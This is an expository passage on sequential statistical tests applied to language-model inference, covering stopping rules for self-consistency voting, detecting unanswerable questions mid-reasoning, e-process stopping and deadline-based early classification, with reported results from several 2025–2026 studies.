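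Auditors who never reach the threshold count all the ballots and learn who won, as far as the paper record shows. By contrast, a clinical trial that runs out of patients keeps its null hypothesis for lack of evidence, and a tester tossing a fair coin may wait forever. Auditors may also stop sampling and count every ballot at any time, for any reason, without raising the risk of confirming a wrong result.

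If officials could run out of time and certify the result without either a threshold crossing or a full hand count, the risk limit would no longer hold. Radcliffe writes that under Texas law a full hand recount "may ultimately be ordered if necessary", but the guarantee requires one whenever the audit stops without a crossing.

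## Language models that stop sampling or reasoning early

A language model writes its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and chooses each token partly at random, so it may answer the same question differently on two attempts. Developers use this variation in *self-consistency*, where they draw many responses to one question and take the most common final answer. In *best-of-N*, they score each response with a second model, the reward model, and return the one with the highest score. Both methods usually draw the same number of responses for every question, which wastes computation on the easy ones.

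A similar problem arises within a single response. Reasoning models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and often continue when more reasoning will not help. Developers can cut the chain short, insert a marker that ends the reasoning, and have the model answer from what it has written so far. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) surveys such methods.

### One bettor for each answer

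Singh and Chowdhury (2026), in *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment*, stop drawing responses when one answer is clearly *dominant*, meaning that the model gives it more than half the time. For each answer, they test the null hypothesis that its share of responses is at most one half. An election audit tests the same hypothesis about the reported winner's share of ballots.

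Election auditors know the reported winner before they draw a ballot, but a language model's candidate answers are unknown until they are sampled, and the leading answer may change. Singh and Chowdhury first tried Wald's test on whichever answer was in the lead, restarting it whenever the lead changed. This worked well in practice, but Wald's error rates don't apply, because the hypotheses depend on the data and each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

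The solution is to give each answer its own bettor, who starts with a wealth of 1 when the answer first appears and bets only on later responses, since the first was bound to match. Before each new response, the bettor estimates the answer's share, p. A match multiplies the wealth by 2p, and a mismatch multiplies it by 2(1 − p). The bettor stakes nothing when p is below one half and caps p at 90%, so a single mismatch can't wipe out the wealth.

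The reward model influences only the estimates, so inaccurate scores can delay a decision but don't make a false one more likely.

The bettors share one error allowance, α. The j-th answer to appear receives α/(j(j + 1)), so with α at 10% the first three answers get 5%, 1.7% and 0.8%, and their thresholds are 20, 60 and 120. As with Darling and Robbins's blocks of coin tosses, the shares of an endless series would add up to exactly α, so some allowance always remains for the next answer.

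The theorem is that the probability of the rule ever certifying a non-dominant answer is at most α. An answer's place j in the order is fixed when it first appears, and later responses are independent of everything before them. If the answer is not dominant, its bettor faces fair or unfavourable odds, so by Ville's inequality the bettor's wealth reaches the threshold with probability at most α/(j(j + 1)). Different answers in a run have different places in the order, so these bounds add up to at most α.

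If every response gives the same answer, the bettor's wealth grows by a factor of 1.8 with each match, reaching 18.9 after five matches and 34 after six. The first answer's threshold is 20, so the rule stops at the seventh response. If one stray answer comes first and the reward scores are all equal, the rule stops at the eleventh response, because the threshold is then 60 and the bettor starts more cautiously. Smaller majorities take much longer. An audit with a 5% risk limit also has a threshold of 20, so the audit figures apply approximately to the first answer, which needs about 150 responses if its share is 60%.

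### What the rule saved

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-3B, a very small model by current standards, on 500 competition mathematics problems. The table shows some of the results.

| Method | Average responses per problem | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 512 | 69.8% |
| Majority vote | 512 | 77.4% |
| Vote weighted by reward scores | 64 | 77.0% |
| One bettor per answer, at most 128 responses | 58 | 77.8% |
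| One bettor per answer, at most 512 responses | 196 | 78.0% |
| Wald's test on the leading answer, at most 512 | about 20 | about 76% |

Singh and Chowdhury emphasise that their rule is 8.2 points more accurate than best-of-N and uses 61.7% fewer responses. Most of the gain in accuracy comes from voting, since a plain majority vote is only 0.6 points less accurate than the rule. Best-of-N gets worse as N grows beyond 32, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a bad response with an undeserved high score. The saving in responses is large partly because 512 is far more than most of these problems need. Compared more fairly, with a fixed 64 responses, the rule is 0.8 points more accurate, a difference of four problems, and uses slightly fewer responses.

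With a limit of 512, the rule certified an answer for 326 of the 500 problems, after 27.5 responses on average. The other 174 problems ran to the limit and used about 91% of the responses. Like the tests of power one, the rule cannot conclude that no answer is dominant, so when a model's responses are evenly divided, sampling continues to the limit. A developer who doesn't need a certificate may prefer Wald's test, which lowers accuracy by less than two points and uses about a tenth of the responses.

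Singh and Chowdhury found no false certificates at any α up to 40%, treating an answer's share among all 512 responses as its true share. The limit α covers the worst case, when an answer's share is about one half, but the average certified answer had a share of around 90%.

Other rules give weaker guarantees about the winning answer or base them on different grounds. *CITE* (Ota, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) certifies that an answer chosen in advance is the model's single most common one, which can be true of an answer with a 30% share. In Singh and Chowdhury's experiment, this method certified an answer for 85.8% of the problems, and 83.7% of those answers were right. The bettors certified 65.2%, of which 94.5% were right. *CGES* (Aghazadeh, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2025) stops when one answer's posterior probability is high enough. It cut the average number of responses from 16 to 6.7 with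 accuracy within 0.4 points of a fixed-size vote, but its guarantees depend on how well the model's confidence reflects whether its answers are right.

### A dominant answer can be wrong

About 18 of the 326 certified answers were wrong, but these may all have occurred without a statistical error, because the theorem concerns only what the model tends to answer. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 60% of the time, a vote among many responses is almost always wrong, which makes it less accurate than a single response. The bettors will certify the wrong answer after about 150 responses. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that voting lowers accuracy on most hard science problems for small models.

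Agreement among a model's answers would be good evidence of correctness if wrong answers rarely matched. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared the same models with their reasoning mode on and off, using 74,944 responses. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. Reasoning makes wrong answers rarer, but the remaining ones look more like a consensus.

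The result also depends on the exact wording of the prompt. Responses to one prompt are independent draws, as the theorem requires, because the model starts afresh from the same text each time. But *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that reordering the options in multiple-choice science questions often changed the majority answer. For gpt-4.1, an older OpenAI model, the content of the majority answer stayed the same under every ordering for only 56% of the questions. With the original prompts, 28% of its cases were confidently wrong for everyone who ran them.

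Suppose a model gives some answer 90% of the time under half of all prompt orderings and 10% of the time under the rest, so the answer's share over all orderings is one half. Someone who samples repeatedly with one ordering has an even chance of having picked a favourable one, in which case they will soon get a certificate. More responses to the same prompt can't reveal the problem. *Realized versus Population Reliability* (2026) treats this kind of dependence as a correlation between responses. The usual certificate then overstates how reliable the model is in general, and more samples help only up to a limit, so the remedy is to use more prompts.

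A guarantee of correctness needs a way to check each response. Mohandas (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models*, assumes such a check and tests whether the model's rate of invalid responses to a question is below a chosen limit. If the test confirms this, the user gets the next response. Otherwise, the system declines to answer. Ruling out an invalid rate of 10% at the 5% level takes at least 29 responses, even if all are valid, since 0.9²⁹ is 4.7%. Reliable checks exist for some mathematics and code, but for many questions an automatic check would be as hard as answering.

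### A threshold from the peaks of earlier chains

In *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a single chain of reasoning to detect questions that can't be answered because information is missing. Without intervention, models declined to answer only 0.5% to 9% of the time on the study's four sets of unanswerable mathematics questions. The null hypothesis is that the question is answerable, so a false alarm stops the model on a question it should have kept working on.

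The running statistic is the density of phrases such as "missing information" and "cannot determine". Xie and colleagues compiled 102 such phrases by comparing reasoning chains written for answerable questions with chains for versions that lacked the necessary facts. Every 250 tokens, the rule divides the number of these phrases by the length of the chain so far.

To set the threshold, they ran each model on 200 answerable grade-school problems and recorded the highest density each chain reached. For a 5% false alarm rate, the threshold is the tenth-highest of these 200 peaks. By the same argument as for Ding and colleagues' simulated streams, the peak for a new question of the same kind exceeds the threshold with probability at most 10/201, or just under 5%.

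The steps within a chain depend on each other, since the model writes each one based on the earlier ones. This doesn't affect the argument, because each chain contributes only its peak. How many times a chain is checked doesn't matter either, and the argument requires only that the questions be comparable.

The study tested 12 models on mathematics questions from four other collections. This table compares the phrase rule with a rule that sets a limit on chain length in the same way. The columns for unanswerable questions show how many each rule stopped.

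| Questions | Phrase rule: false alarms | Phrase rule: unanswerable | Tokens saved on unanswerable | Length rule: false alarms | Length rule: unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school problems | 5.4% | 71% | 63% | 4.5% | 32% |
| Simpler word problems | 5.5% | 49% | 41% | 0.6% | 9% |
| Competition problems | 3.2% | 73% | 68% | 20.7% | 62% |
| High-school and college mathematics | 2.6% | 75% | 70% | 12.9% | 40% |

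The phrase rule has less power on the simpler word problems because many chains end before the first look at 250 tokens.

Xie and colleagues also tried a rule based on the gaps between phrases, with a stricter threshold at each look to allow for repeated testing. They acknowledge that this correction wrongly assumes the looks are independent. The rule's false alarm rate still stayed below 4% on average in all four collections, but it had slightly less power than the threshold from peaks.

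### When the questions change

The 5% limit holds only if new questions resemble the ones used to set the threshold. A length limit learned from grade-school problems stops the model on a fifth of answerable competition problems, because harder problems take longer. Signals from inside the model can do even worse. Xie and colleagues trained a classifier on the internal activations of Qwen3-14B and set its threshold the same way, and it gave false alarms on 6% of the grade-school problems but on about 40% of the competition problems and the high-school and college questions.

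The phrases carried over better on average across the 12 models, presumably because "missing information" means much the same in an easy problem as in a hard one. With MiMo-7B, however, the phrase rule stopped 14% of the simpler word problems that had answers. The random choice of 200 calibration problems would usually move this rate by only a percentage point or two, so the change in questions is a likelier cause. On graduate-level science questions, the rule kept false alarms low, at 2.6%, but stopped only 32% of the questions meant to be unanswerable. Some of those questions still had a recognisable answer after the researchers removed their context.

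*Conformal Thinking* (2026) also learns thresholds from earlier chains, one for stopping when the model is confident and another for giving up when its confidence isn't growing enough. This calibration needs a fair number of examples. With 50 chains, a standard 95% bound (Hoeffding's) adds 17 percentage points to the observed error rate, so even a rule that made no mistakes on them couldn't be certified at a 5% or 10% error rate.

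### An e-process on a single chain

*Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (Lee, Han and Kim, 2026) does not use earlier chains. After each paragraph of reasoning, the method makes the model state its current answer, then counts how many paragraphs in a row have ended in that answer. The signal is this count divided by 8, capped at 1, with some smoothing.

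Two bettors follow the signal. The first gains wealth when the signal is above its own slow-moving average, and if that wealth reaches 1/α, the model stops and gives its current answer. The second gains wealth when the signal falls, and if that wealth reaches its threshold, the model stops without answering. Ville's inequality doesn't require independent steps, so it applies to a chain of reasoning as long as the bets are fair under the null hypothesis.

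The first bettor tests the null hypothesis that the signal doesn't tend to rise above its recent average. Rejecting it doesn't show whether the current answer is right or whether more reasoning would improve it. If a model gives the same answer after every paragraph from the start, the first bettor reaches a threshold of 10 after about 15 paragraphs and 100 after about 27, whether the answer is right or wrong.

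The null hypothesis is also false for ordinary chains, because a model usually settles on an answer and the moving average lags behind. If it were true, the bettor's average wealth at the end of a chain would be at most 1, but Lee and colleagues measured averages between 158 and 1,118 for their 12 combinations of model and question set. For such cases, they prove a weaker limit on the probability of a false alarm, equal to α times the average final wealth. With α at 10%, this limit is at least 15.8, so it has no effect, because a probability can't exceed 1.

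They also measured how often a chain stopped on a wrong answer when the full chain would have reached the right one, which is the error that matters to a user. With α at 10%, this happened in 25.6% of all chains, and in 16% to 41% for individual combinations. With α at 1%, it happened in 13.5%. Lowering α reduces these errors, but α is not the error rate. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend adding a calibration step when a strict limit is necessary.

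The e-process saves computation more effectively than Conformal Thinking. Across three models and four sets of mathematics problems, full reasoning chains were right 72.6% of the time. When the models could use at most half of the tokens, the e-process reached 57.4% accuracy and the best version of Conformal Thinking reached 44.1%, with 50 calibration chains. When the rules could stop early only to answer, and not to give up, accuracy was 56.7% and 54.5%, so most of the advantage came from deciding when to give up.

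These token counts include the tokens used to ask for provisional answers, which add between 45% and 85% to the length of a full chain. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) also counts these tokens, along with the reasoning that some systems have to resend to the model each time they ask.

A developer who knows what questions to expect should set a threshold from the peaks of earlier chains and recheck it when the questions change. The e-process is more useful when no suitable earlier chains exist, but α is then a setting to adjust and doesn't guarantee an error rate.

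Bettors who watch repeated answers don't have this problem, because the hypothesis that the model gives a particular answer at most half the time sets fair odds for the next response. Nobody knows the corresponding odds for the next paragraph of a chain of reasoning that still needs to continue.

### Thresholds that narrow towards a deadline

Chains of reasoning have a maximum length, and many other streams have a deadline. A camera at a border checkpoint, for example, must decide whether a face is real or a photograph before the traveller has passed. Researchers call this problem *early classification of time series*. Wald's thresholds stay constant, but the best thresholds usually move closer together as a deadline approaches.

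Suppose a coin is biased to land heads either 60% or 40% of the time, a wrong verdict carries a penalty of 10, and each toss carries a penalty of 0.2. At the deadline, the tester picks the more probable bias. With one toss left, the tester should stop if one bias has a 59% probability. Another toss could change the verdict only if it favored the other bias, and would lower the expected penalty for an error by just 0.1, which is less than the penalty for tossing. The tester should toss again only if the more probable bias has a probability below 58%. With two tosses left, the cut-off is about 64%, because two tosses can shift the probabilities further. Working back from the deadline in this way, called *backward induction*, gives the best threshold at every step.

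The calculation needs the exact probabilities and takes a great deal of computation for real data such as video. In *Learning the Optimal Stopping for Early Classification within Finite Horizons*, Ebihara, Miyagawa and colleagues (2025) use training examples to estimate both the likelihood ratios and the expected loss from continuing. They tested their method on data including videos of real and faked faces and clips of human actions. It didn't always make fewer errors than constant thresholds at the same average speed, but its stopping times varied less, with variance 31% lower for the face videos and only 2% lower for one set of action clips.

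Their thresholds minimise the average loss from errors and waiting, but don't limit the chance of a false alarm. They are also set using training examples, so they may fit badly if the stream changes.

Early classification has a further problem in streams that aren't already divided into separate examples. *When is Early Classification of Time Series Meaningful?* (2021) gives the example of a system that listens for the word "cat" and decides after hearing "ca", when the speaker is actually saying "cattle". The system could retract its decision, but the point of deciding early is to let someone act early, and they can't do that if they must wait until a retraction is impossible. Achenchabe, Bondu and colleagues (2021), in *Early Classification of Time Series is Meaningful*, reject the criticism and point to uses in healthcare, transport and finance.

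The objection is strongest when an action is hard to undo. If a camera flags a traveller by mistake, a border guard can take a second look, which causes a short delay. But a language model that stops after reaching a wrong answer gives that answer to the user without generating the paragraphs that would have corrected it.
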